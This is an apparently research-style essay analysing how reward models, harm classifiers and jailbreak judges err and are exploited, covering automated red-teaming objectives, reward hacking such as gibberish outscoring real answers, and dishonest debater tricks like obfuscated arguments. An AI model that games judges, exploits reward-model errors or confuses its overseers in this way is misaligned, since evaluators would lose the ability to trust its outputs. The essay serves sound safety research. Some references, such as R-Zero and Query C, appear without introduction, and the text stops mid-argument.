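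A simple model shows why the two figures can differ so much. Suppose each score is the sum of the response's true quality $q$, an error $c$ that both reward models share, and a private error $u_1$ or $u_2$:

$$R_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad R_2 = q + c + u_2.$$

The gap between the scores is then $R_1 - R_2 = u_1 - u_2$. Quality cancels out, so if the private errors are unrelated to quality, the size of the gap says nothing about whether an ordinary response is good. The lopsided objective is different:

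$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the first term is $-9(q + c)$, which directly rewards the attacker for low quality. The attacker must also keep $R_1$ above its floor, so it has to find responses whose low quality is offset by a large $u_1$. In this search, a wider gap between the reward models goes with a worse response.

An ablation fits this account. The strict success rate was 92.9% for the full method, 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% without the unequal weights and zero without the floor. Equal weights clearly did badly, though it is unclear whether Bukharin and colleagues removed these parts one at a time or cumulatively. They also use one symbol for both the spread and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, so it is somewhat unclear what the correlations measure. If they were computed with $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, the −0.70 partly reflects how well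 $R_2$ detects very bad responses.

The correlations suggest that penalizing disagreement is the weakest way to use it. Most responses are ordinary, so subtracting disagreement from every response's reward mostly adds noise. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models against ensembles of five reward models and found that subtracting the spread of the scores from their average made little difference. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared ways of combining five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to mathematics problems. No rule, including a penalty for disagreement, clearly beat the plain average.

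A disagreement filter is more likely to work if it removes only extreme cases, where disagreement is somewhat informative. With a low threshold, it would discard good and bad responses almost indiscriminately. Disagreement works best as a search target, because a search can produce extreme cases that hardly ever occur otherwise. But the −0.70 figure comes from a search that set a minimum for one score and weighted the other heavily, so it may not hold for a search that simply maximises the spread.

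### Errors that every judge shares

The shared error $c$ also cancels out of the gap between the scores. The lopsided objective doesn't correct for this, because a response that both models overrate has a high $c$, which lowers the attacker's reward and steers Adv-RM away from such responses. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss bad responses if all the reward models score them highly.

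An example with two responses and two judges shows the problem. It uses Afrin and Shihab's definition of disagreement, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

| | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average score | Error of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Response B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

A search for disagreement picks Response A, which the average scores correctly. A language model trained on the average learns to write Response B.

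Afrin and Shihab work out the general case. If each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

These always add up to $\sigma^2$. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$. For independent judges, both quantities are 0.5. With a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.05 and the variance of the average's error rises to 0.95. The judges are individually no worse than before and now seem to be in close agreement, but averaging them achieves almost nothing. (The formulas assume that neither judge is systematically stricter, which would add disagreement of its own.)

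The error matters more when a system searches for high scores. Suppose it generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors in the average have tails no heavier than a normal curve's, the winning score overstates the response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ in expectation, where $v$ is the variance of those errors. For 32 responses, the limit is 1.86 with independent judges and 2.57 with the correlated pair.

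A developer can't tell from the judges' scores alone which situation applies. Two scores of 8 are as consistent with a true quality of 4 as with a true quality of 8, so the developer needs outside evidence. Noise in that evidence looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Suppose a developer measures two independent judges against a standard whose errors have variance 0.5. The error in the judges' average score will seem to have a variance of 1.0 instead of 0.5, while the disagreement between them stays the same.

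In theory, two outside standards with unrelated errors would fix this. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as standards. The correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the rankings did not agree on which responses were better. Measured against a single held-out reward model, a panel of four others was worth about 1.5 independent judges. By Afrin and Shihab's own argument, noise in the held-out model may make that figure too low.

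Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided a model as the standard. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators gave the gold label. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

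On a test of preferences between responses, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the sentence pairs. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because accuracy was only 63.1% on the pairs where the judges split. From Kohli's counts, the majority vote was wrong on about 280 of 1,000 pairs, and the judges split on about 250 of those. Reviewing every split would therefore catch about nine in ten of the majority vote's errors, but would mean reviewing 68% of the pairs. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be defensible, since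 many pairs were chosen because people disagree about them.

That high share applies to a fixed set of cases. Training against the reward models changes the cases and favours errors that averaging doesn't remove. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against five reward models that differed even in their pretraining seeds. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but in roughly half of the chatbot's answers after training. In a summarising task, training doubled the length of the summaries. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so the spread between their scores did not reveal the problem.

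Ensembles appear to express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but understate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. More varied members help. In a test that picked the best of many Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for a panel of language models judging mathematics. The panel's reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

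A search for failures doesn't have to use disagreement. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used only the target's own score and found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases. This works because anyone can see that gibberish is a bad answer. For a fluent answer with a subtle mistake, the developer would still need a reliable way to judge it.

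### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A system can get that judgement during training by passing difficult comparisons to a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small reward model to compare two responses, with DeepSeek-R1 as the slower but stronger judge. The uncertainty score comes from a single model and measures how far a pair of responses lies from the training data in the model's internal representation. The method doesn't send a pair to the stronger judge just because the predicted preference is near 50%, since that judge can't settle a comparison on which people would split.

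The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when the system sends the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random ones.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
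| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the judge only the uncertain pairs, 42.5% of the total, captured 86% of the possible gain. On RM-Bench, whose responses are designed to mislead reward models with their style, sending 44.1% captured 69%. The uncertain pairs took the judge longer than random ones, so judging time fell by less than the number of calls. On RewardBench, the uncertain pairs took 609 seconds, compared with 541 for random pairs and 1,113 for all pairs.

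The effect on trained language models was small. On Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% when the judge received about 18% of the pairs, chosen at random, and 29.8% when it received a similar share chosen for uncertainty.

Because this score measures distance from the training data, it has an advantage over ensemble disagreement. It can flag a strange response even if every available reward model would overrate it. But it may not help with a habit like overusing lists, because 8% of the training answers already contained lists, so no single answer with a list would look unusual. The judge must also be free of the reward model's errors, and Llama 405B's verdicts on Llama-Nemotron are a reason not to assume that it is.

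### Dropping responses on which judges split

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to ignore the cases where it occurs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, and two other language models rated each response against a list of criteria. If the ratings differed by more than a set share of the scale (30% in the medical runs), the response received the average reward of the other responses to the same question. GRPO rewards responses relative to their group, so this response then had no direct effect on training.

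The table gives scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The best result with a single judge was 0.339.

| Judges and how their ratings were combined | All responses kept | Split responses dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by each judge's confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Dropping the most disputed responses helped by 3 to 4 points in both cases, but the result was very sensitive to the threshold. On a subset of 1,000 conversations, the score with the first pair of judges was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. The fall at 14% fits the idea that mild disagreement is a poor indicator of quality. There is no obvious reason why dropping only 2% would do harm, so much of the variation may be chance differences between training runs. The reported intervals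 for HealthBench account for the choice of conversations but not for differences between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times, and the lead over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not significant.

They also tested the filter without the combined reward. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, dropping the responses on which it and DeepSeek disagreed raised the HealthBench score only from 33.9% to 34.2%.

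The judges disagreed mostly because one was stricter than the other. Across four related runs, the filter dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of those dropped. Some of this difference could be a constant offset, which developers could remove by putting the judges on a common scale. But in one example, GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response that contradicted an explicit criterion, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The disagreement exposed GPT-4o-mini's mistake, which a stronger judge could have confirmed. Because the filter dropped the response, the language model was not penalised for it.

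This rule therefore favours a bad response that the judges disagree about over one that both recognise as bad. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter may discard cases where only one judge correctly spotted a safety problem.

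## Automated red-teaming and errors of the harm classifier

Automated red-teaming searches for prompts that make a language model produce harmful output. An attacker model writes the prompts, and its reward is a classifier's estimate of how likely the target model's response is to be harmful. The attacker therefore gets as much reward for a harmless response that the classifier flags by mistake as for a harmful one. These mistakes are a nuisance in red-teaming, whereas attacks on reward models look for them deliberately.

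### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a target model gives 10,000 responses, of which 50 are truly harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it flags 45 harmful responses and 199 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, is only 18%, although it classifies about 98% of responses correctly. Precision is even lower with a safer target. If only 5 of the responses were harmful, the classifier would flag 4 or 5 harmful responses and 200 harmless ones.

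These figures are plausible. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) sampled sentences from the language model GPT-2-xl and found that fewer than 1% were toxic, using an existing classifier in place of human judges. The classifiers they trained correctly labeled more than 99% of the nontoxic sentences and 76% of the toxic ones. If 1% of sentences were toxic and the false-alarm rate were also 1%, these classifiers would flag 76 toxic sentences and 99 harmless ones in every 10,000.

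Repeated attempts add to the problem, because many studies count an attack as successful if the classifier flags any of the responses. If the false-alarm rate is 2% and errors are independent, a prompt that never produces anything harmful still has an 87% chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts.

### How optimisation shifts the search

Random sampling finds false alarms in proportion to how common they are. An attacker that trains on the classifier's score can do worse. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model that writes ordinary text. As Yun, St-Charles and colleagues show in *Active Attacks* (2025), the best attacker under this objective writes prompt $x$ with probability

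$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\bar R(x)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and $\bar R(x)$ is the average harm score of the target's responses to $x$.

Suppose each of the 244 flagged responses came from a different prompt. If the responses all have the same score, training makes each prompt more common by the same factor. The classifier may soon flag nearly every response the attacker elicits, but still only 18% of them will be harmful. If the false alarms score 0.95 and the harmful responses 0.85, then with $\beta = 0.05$ each false alarm gains about 7.4 times as much weight as a harmful response, and the harmful share falls to 3%. If the scores are reversed, it rises to 63%.

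Optimisation does not have to favour the classifier's errors, but there are two reasons to expect that it often will. False alarms outnumber real cases, so the highest score is more likely to belong to a false alarm. The target's safety training also discourages harmful responses without discouraging harmless ones that the classifier mislabels as harmful.

### The curiosity-driven objective

An attacker trained only on the harm score tends to find one prompt that works and repeat it with small changes. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for variety. Their full objective for the attacker $\pi$ is the average of

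$$R(y) + G(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x),$$

where $z$ is a short list of example instructions given to the attacker, $x$ is the prompt it writes and $y$ is the target's response.

- $R(y)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is toxic.
- $G(x)$ is the penalty on gibberish. It equals minus the probability, according to a separate detector, that the prompt is gibberish.
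- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting model, and this penalty also keeps the prompts close to natural language.
- $-\lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z)$ is an entropy bonus, which pays more for prompts that the attacker itself was unlikely to write.
- The $B_i$ are two novelty rewards. One is higher when the prompt shares few word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other when its meaning differs from theirs.

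Hong and colleagues used the gibberish penalty when the target was an instruction-following model, because they wanted prompts that a real user might type. The detector recognises random characters, lists of unrelated words and badly ungrammatical sentences. Such text is improbable and always new, so the entropy and novelty terms would otherwise reward it. With the penalty, most of the prompts were not gibberish. But the penalty applies only to the prompt, so a fluent question still scores highly on every term if the classifier mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one.

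This seems to have happened when Hong and colleagues attacked Llama 2, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses, but most of the main examples in the paper are odd. When asked "What is the most important thing a child can do for a parent?", Llama 2 replied that the question was incoherent because children cannot support anyone, and the classifier gave this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. A polite reply that college football is not a real activity got 51%, and one telling the user that a language model cannot become a doctor got 94%. A fourth reply, which denied that Chinese cooks have personal lives, could at least be read as demeaning.

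The other instruction-following runs produced 40,000 prompts each. If this one did too, the 196 successes are 0.49% of the total, and a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless response in 200 would produce about as many even if no response were toxic. Sixteen people also spent five minutes each trying to provoke Llama 2, and none got a response that scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that automated search finds failures that people overlook. The examples suggest instead that the attacker succeeded where people failed because it only had to raise the score, while they were trying to get toxic responses.

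Casper and colleagues saw a plainer case a year earlier, when they looked for prompts that made GPT-3 state falsehoods. They first used a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims, which correctly classified 75–78% of held-out claims. The attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably labelled false. The researchers then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own sentences as true, false or neither, and 18% were labelled "neither". A classifier trained on these labels was harder to fool because it could label text that makes no claim as "neither". With this classifier, the attacker instead produced prompts about American politics, and the responses appeared to touch on subjects common in misinformation. That result is more relevant, though it does not establish that the statements were false.

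### Thresholds and a changing target

Two later methods change what the attacker gains from a high score. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiveR-CT* that a response with a harm score of 0.96 is hardly more useful to a developer than one with 0.83, especially since the classifier is imperfect. They turn the harm score and the gibberish score into constraints. The attacker has to keep its average harm score above a chosen level, such as 0.7, and otherwise maximises variety. The weight on the harm score rises when the average is below that level and falls when it is above.

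DiveR-CT also changed how the attacker is rewarded for prompts with new meanings. Hong and colleagues compared each new prompt with every earlier one, so after thousands of prompts the average similarity barely changed, and the attacker could repeat an unusual prompt and still earn a high novelty score. DiveR-CT compares a prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours, which include any recent copies. At a success rate of about 69%, DiveR-CT scored 0.96 on a measure of variety in wording, compared with 0.56 for the older method. At about 87%, the scores were 0.73 and 0.53.

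To check whether the attackers were exploiting the classifier, Zhao and colleagues rescored the results with a second classifier not used in training. An attacker that maximised only the harm score did much worse on the second classifier than on the first, and demanding a higher success rate widened the gap. DiveR-CT lost less of its success on the second classifier. That classifier's name identifies it as a hate-speech detector for Danish, so its scores on English text are weak evidence about which responses were harmful, though the test itself is a good idea. A threshold also removes only the incentive to push scores ever higher, and a false alarm scored at 0.8 still counts as much towards the constraint as a real case with the same score.

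*Active Attacks* changes the target instead. At regular intervals, Yun and colleagues train the target to refuse every prompt that the classifier has counted as a success so far, then restart the attacker from scratch. The attacker no longer gets any reward for the old prompts, so it has to find new ones, much as a curious agent leaves a room it has learned to predict. The method adds about 6% to the training time. In a cross-test, 31.28% of the prompts from *Active Attacks* succeeded against a target trained on the prompts of an otherwise similar method with a fixed target. Only 0.07% of that method's prompts succeeded against a target trained on the prompts from *Active Attacks*.

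The cross-test shows that the search explored a wider range of prompts, but not that what it found was harmful. A single classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplied the reward, and its output determined which prompts the target learned to refuse and whether the final model counted as having defended itself. Yun and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a different classifier and again found a wider variety of successful attacks, but in that run the new classifier also supplied the reward.

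False alarms do more damage here than in a search with a fixed target, because the target learns to refuse the harmless prompts that triggered them. One of the paper's example prompts asks whether it is wrong to dislike someone from a different race. A user could ask that in good faith, and the target could answer it well. The defence rate, which averaged 99.7% after training, does not measure this damage, since a model that refused everything would score about 100%. Six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning showed no loss of ability, but none measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

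### Rewarding disagreement about refusals

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming*, make disagreement itself the target. They call a mismatch between the model's decision to refuse and an external evaluator's view of the prompt a refusal gap. A probe reads the model's internal activations to determine whether it is refusing, and the evaluator gives the prompt a score $s$ between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), with a cut-off $\tau$. The attacker's reward, apart from bonuses for variety, is

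$$G = \lambda_{\text{over}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{refuses},\ s<\tau]\,(1-s) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{under}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answers},\ s>\tau]\,s,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. The first term pays for prompts that the model refuses and the evaluator considers safe (over-refusal). The second pays for prompts that the model answers and the evaluator considers unsafe (under-refusal).

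The formula contains the model's decision and the evaluator's score, but not the truth about the prompt. The table gives the reward before weighting, with $\tau = 0.5$.

| The prompt is in fact | Target model | Evaluator's score | Reward | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | The model |
| Harmless | Answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | The evaluator |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0.1 | 0.9 | The model |
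| Harmful | Refuses | 0.1 | 0.9 | The evaluator |
| Harmful | Answers | 0.1 | 0 | Both |

The reward is largest when the evaluator is most confident, so the attacker gets a larger reward when the evaluator is confidently wrong than when it is unsure. The probe can also be wrong, and Chen and colleagues suspect that one of their two versions overfitted and gave the attacker misleading rewards. Even when the evaluator and the probe are both right, a model can answer a dangerous request with a warning and no dangerous detail, and the formula counts this as under-refusal because the evaluator scores only the prompt.

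The paper reports how well five possible evaluators recognise prompts that a model should refuse. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (the share of harmful cases caught), were 96 for WildGuard, 93 for GPT-4, 90 for Llama Guard 2, 88 for Aegis-Guard and 80 for the original Llama Guard. If half the prompts are harmful and the evaluator misses harmful prompts as often as it flags harmless ones, an evaluator with an F1 of 96 misclassifies about 4% of prompts, and one with an F1 of 80 misclassifies about 20%.

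Whether such an evaluator is good enough depends on the model it is judging. If the evaluator errs on a share $e$ of prompts and the model on a share $m$, and their errors are independent, then the evaluator is the one at fault in

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+m(1-e)}$$

of their disagreements. For the best evaluator ($e = 0.04$), this is 14% if the model errs on 20% of prompts, 50% if it errs on 4%, and 80% if it errs on 1%. For the worst evaluator and the best of these models, it is 96%. The better the model, the more a refusal gap shows about the evaluator. These figures are for prompts chosen at random, and an attacker trained to find gaps will not keep to that mix.

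The weights can make this problem worse. Chen and colleagues set each weight to the batch size divided by the number of gaps of that type, to encourage the attacker to find both types. If a batch of 100 prompts contains 50 over-refusals and two under-refusals, the weights are 2 and 50, so the reward for an under-refusal is 25 times as large. If the model almost never answers a harmful prompt, under-refusals will be rare and most of them will be the evaluator's mistakes, but they will receive the largest rewards.

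Chen and colleagues report that their method finds more gaps, and more varied ones, than earlier methods. They use WildGuard as the evaluator when counting these gaps, and do not separate them by whether the model or the evaluator was wrong. They acknowledge that the evaluator can err in either direction, and suggest adding more evaluators or human review. The method makes sense as a way of choosing prompts for people to examine, because either kind of error is worth correcting. Training the model to agree with the evaluator on every gap would copy the evaluator's mistakes into the model.

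### Audits of the judges

Published research also uses this kind of classifier, usually called a judge, to measure attack success rates. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 randomly chosen responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Three language-model judges agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of the responses. The experts agreed with each other on 93.4%, so the judges seem about as reliable as people.

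Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 6,642 human labels. They collected responses from four target models under several attacks and had people label only those flagged by one judge, StrongREJECT. By their counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper's percentages for the two groups are swapped, but it also reports that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.) StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was therefore about 22%, close to the 18% in the example with 10,000 responses. When they tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the same responses, average accuracy was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

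The two studies are compatible. A random sample of responses contains many easy cases, while one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the second study. "A coin flip" fairly describes how well a second judge sorts responses that a first has flagged, but not how well judges do on all of a model's responses. The flagged responses matter most for automated red-teaming, since the attacker learns from them and the developer reads them.

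Schwinn and colleagues also compared several attacks, including best-of-N, which searches through up to 10,000 versions of a prompt, each with small random changes. Against the small model Gemma-3-1B, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. For several attacks, they also followed the responses as the optimisation progressed and found no consistent rise in how harmful people considered them.

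Other audits give both precision and recall. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two collections. One collection excludes refusals and contains 330 responses, of which only 73 were successful jailbreaks. The recall figures for that collection and the precision of JADES can be calculated from the other scores that Mu reports.

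| Judge | Study | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a short instruction | Gao | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a short instruction | Gao | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a short instruction | Gao | 88.9% | 5.9% |
| JailbreakBench judge | Mu | 64.7% | 75% |
| JADES | Mu | 87% | 92% |

The trained classifier flagged too much, and the general-purpose models missed much or most of the harm. The latter were small and used an instruction that Gao had not tuned, so larger judges may do better. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of the 330 responses correctly. It flagged 85 responses, of which 55 were real successes and 30, more than a third, were not, and it missed another 18 successes. These errors partly cancel, so its success rate of 26% is close to the true 22%. That may be accurate enough for a study that reports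 only a success rate, but a developer who trains on the flagged responses would also be training on the false positives.

JADES, the most accurate judge in both of Mu's collections, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each. StrongREJECT, the second most accurate, checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is. Mu used the same language model for every judge except the HarmBench classifier, so these results suggest that judges are more accurate when they check for particular content than when they give a single overall verdict. The StrongREJECT result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 22% precision, because Schwinn and colleagues used a different version of that judge on responses from much more intensive attacks.

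Schwinn and colleagues and Gao both recommend multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but ignores the missed cases. The full correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

For the HarmBench classifier, the true rate is 0.86 times the reported rate, so multiplying by precision alone (0.835) comes close. For Phi-3.5-mini the factor is 1.25, so the true rate is higher than the reported one and multiplying by precision moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Precision also falls as real successes become rarer, so a precision measured on one attack or target model does not carry over to another.

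Error rates can also differ by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge against 600 hand-labelled attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks overall, but 7.6% of those about chemical threats. It missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall, with 33% missed in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A difference in measured attack success between two subjects could therefore reflect the judge's errors as much as the models' behavior.

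### Checking what the search finds

The most direct remedy is to have people review the flagged responses, which is often practical. In the example with 10,000 responses, they would have to read 244 to separate the 45 real cases from the 199 false ones. Finding the 5 harmful responses that the classifier missed is much harder, because a random sample of 500 unflagged responses would most likely contain none of them.

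Reviewers also need the expertise to judge what they read. The labellers for *AI Security Leaderboard* were experts in red-teaming but not in biology or chemistry, so they could tell whether a model had complied more easily than whether its answer was dangerous. Schwinn and colleagues avoided this problem by asking labellers only about compliance. Under their rules, instructions that would fail in practice still count as harmful. This makes the labels more consistent, but a success rate based on them measures how often the model complies rather than how dangerous its answers are.

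A second judge costs less. Suppose it has the same error rates as the classifier in the example and its errors are independent of the classifier's. If a response counts only when both flag it, about 40 real cases and 4 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 18% to 91%. If the second judge repeats half of the classifier's false alarms, about 100 remain and precision rises only to 29%.

The evidence suggests that judges share errors. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. They also tested each judge on the responses that all the others had got wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall but 17% to 30% accurate on these responses. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would not have fallen. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting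 the attack as a success, which helps if the judge's errors are scattered but not if it misreads that kind of response every time.

The AI company Anthropic added a different check after attacks wrongly counted as successes had harmed its training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Part of the training data came from automated red-teaming, in which language models judged whether each response was harmful and not a refusal. Classifiers trained on every attack that passed this test blocked too many harmless prompts. In many of these attacks, the response had not answered the dangerous question. Including them added noise to the training data and made the classifiers perform worse on Anthropic's automated tests.

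Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each response with a reference answer to the original question, written by a model without safety training. They kept an attack only if another language model judged that the response contained enough of the same information. They could also add a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, so that the classifiers would not learn to block whole subjects. When used, the attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training data. An improved version of the classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, though that figure reflects the whole system, not just the filter.

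The filter works because it checks whether a response contains an answer, and a response that merely sounds dangerous does not. However, a response that reveals different but equally dangerous information may not overlap enough with the reference, and the filter will then discard a real attack. Losing some real attacks is acceptable when the aim is clean training data and attacks are easy to generate. If a developer used the same filter to measure how often attacks succeed, each discarded attack would make the target look safer than it is.

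## Debate and arguments the judge cannot check

Anthropic could filter its attacks because it had reference answers to compare them with. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant for questions for which nobody has a reference answer. Two AIs debate, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

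The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down to one disputed point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only one step, a call to a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A human can check which version the company runs without understanding the program. If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds reduce an argument of a million steps to one step.

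### When confusion pays

R-Zero's challenger gets its highest reward when the solver is evenly split. A debater is rewarded for winning, so with an evenly split judge it earns only half the maximum on average. Suppose the debater with the true answer wins 90% of clear debates. If the debate is so confusing that the judge guesses, that debater's chance of winning falls to 50% and its opponent's rises from 10% to 50%. Confusing the judge therefore helps only a debater who would otherwise probably lose.

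A debater's incentive to confuse the judge depends on who chooses the sides. If the rules assign a debater the false answer, it always has this incentive. A debater that picks its own answer can do better by picking the true one and winning 90% of the time, but only if it can explain that answer to the judge. Otherwise the judge has to guess, and a confusing argument for a false answer wins just as often.

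Other protocols reward a model for changing the judge's belief. In market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, one model predicts what a human will believe after hearing the arguments, and a second model is rewarded for arguments that shift this prediction. Suppose the prediction is 90% for the true answer, and a baffling argument would leave the human at 50%. The second model is at first rewarded heavily for that argument, but the first model then learns to predict 50% from the start, and the argument earns nothing more. The second model now gains most from a clear explanation that brings the human back to 90%. If no such explanation exists, the prediction stays at 50%, which is useless but not misleading. Market making offers less protection against an argument that convinces the human of something false and that no counterargument can undo.

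### Tricks with a fix

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. The researchers accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges were attentive but unlikely to solve the debated problems themselves. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

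| Trick | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers and steering away from weak points | Debaters state explicit claims, and each round continues with one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate went on |
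| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing the next disputed claim costs part of the chooser's score |
| Exaggerating confidence | A scoring rule for probabilities replaces simple wins |

The last rule matters because exaggeration otherwise wins most of the time. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true in 98% of cases. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%, which is closer to the outcome in 98 cases out of 100. Under the logarithmic score used for Query C, the honest debater averages −0.14 bits and the dishonest one −0.27, because the score heavily penalizes near-certainty in the few cases where the claim is false.

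### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found no debate rule that counters obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false claim that contain an error neither the debaters nor the judge can practically locate. Both debaters may know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can't say where the argument goes wrong.

They give a recipe in formal logic. Let $F$ be the false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, and then argues for two steps:

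$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

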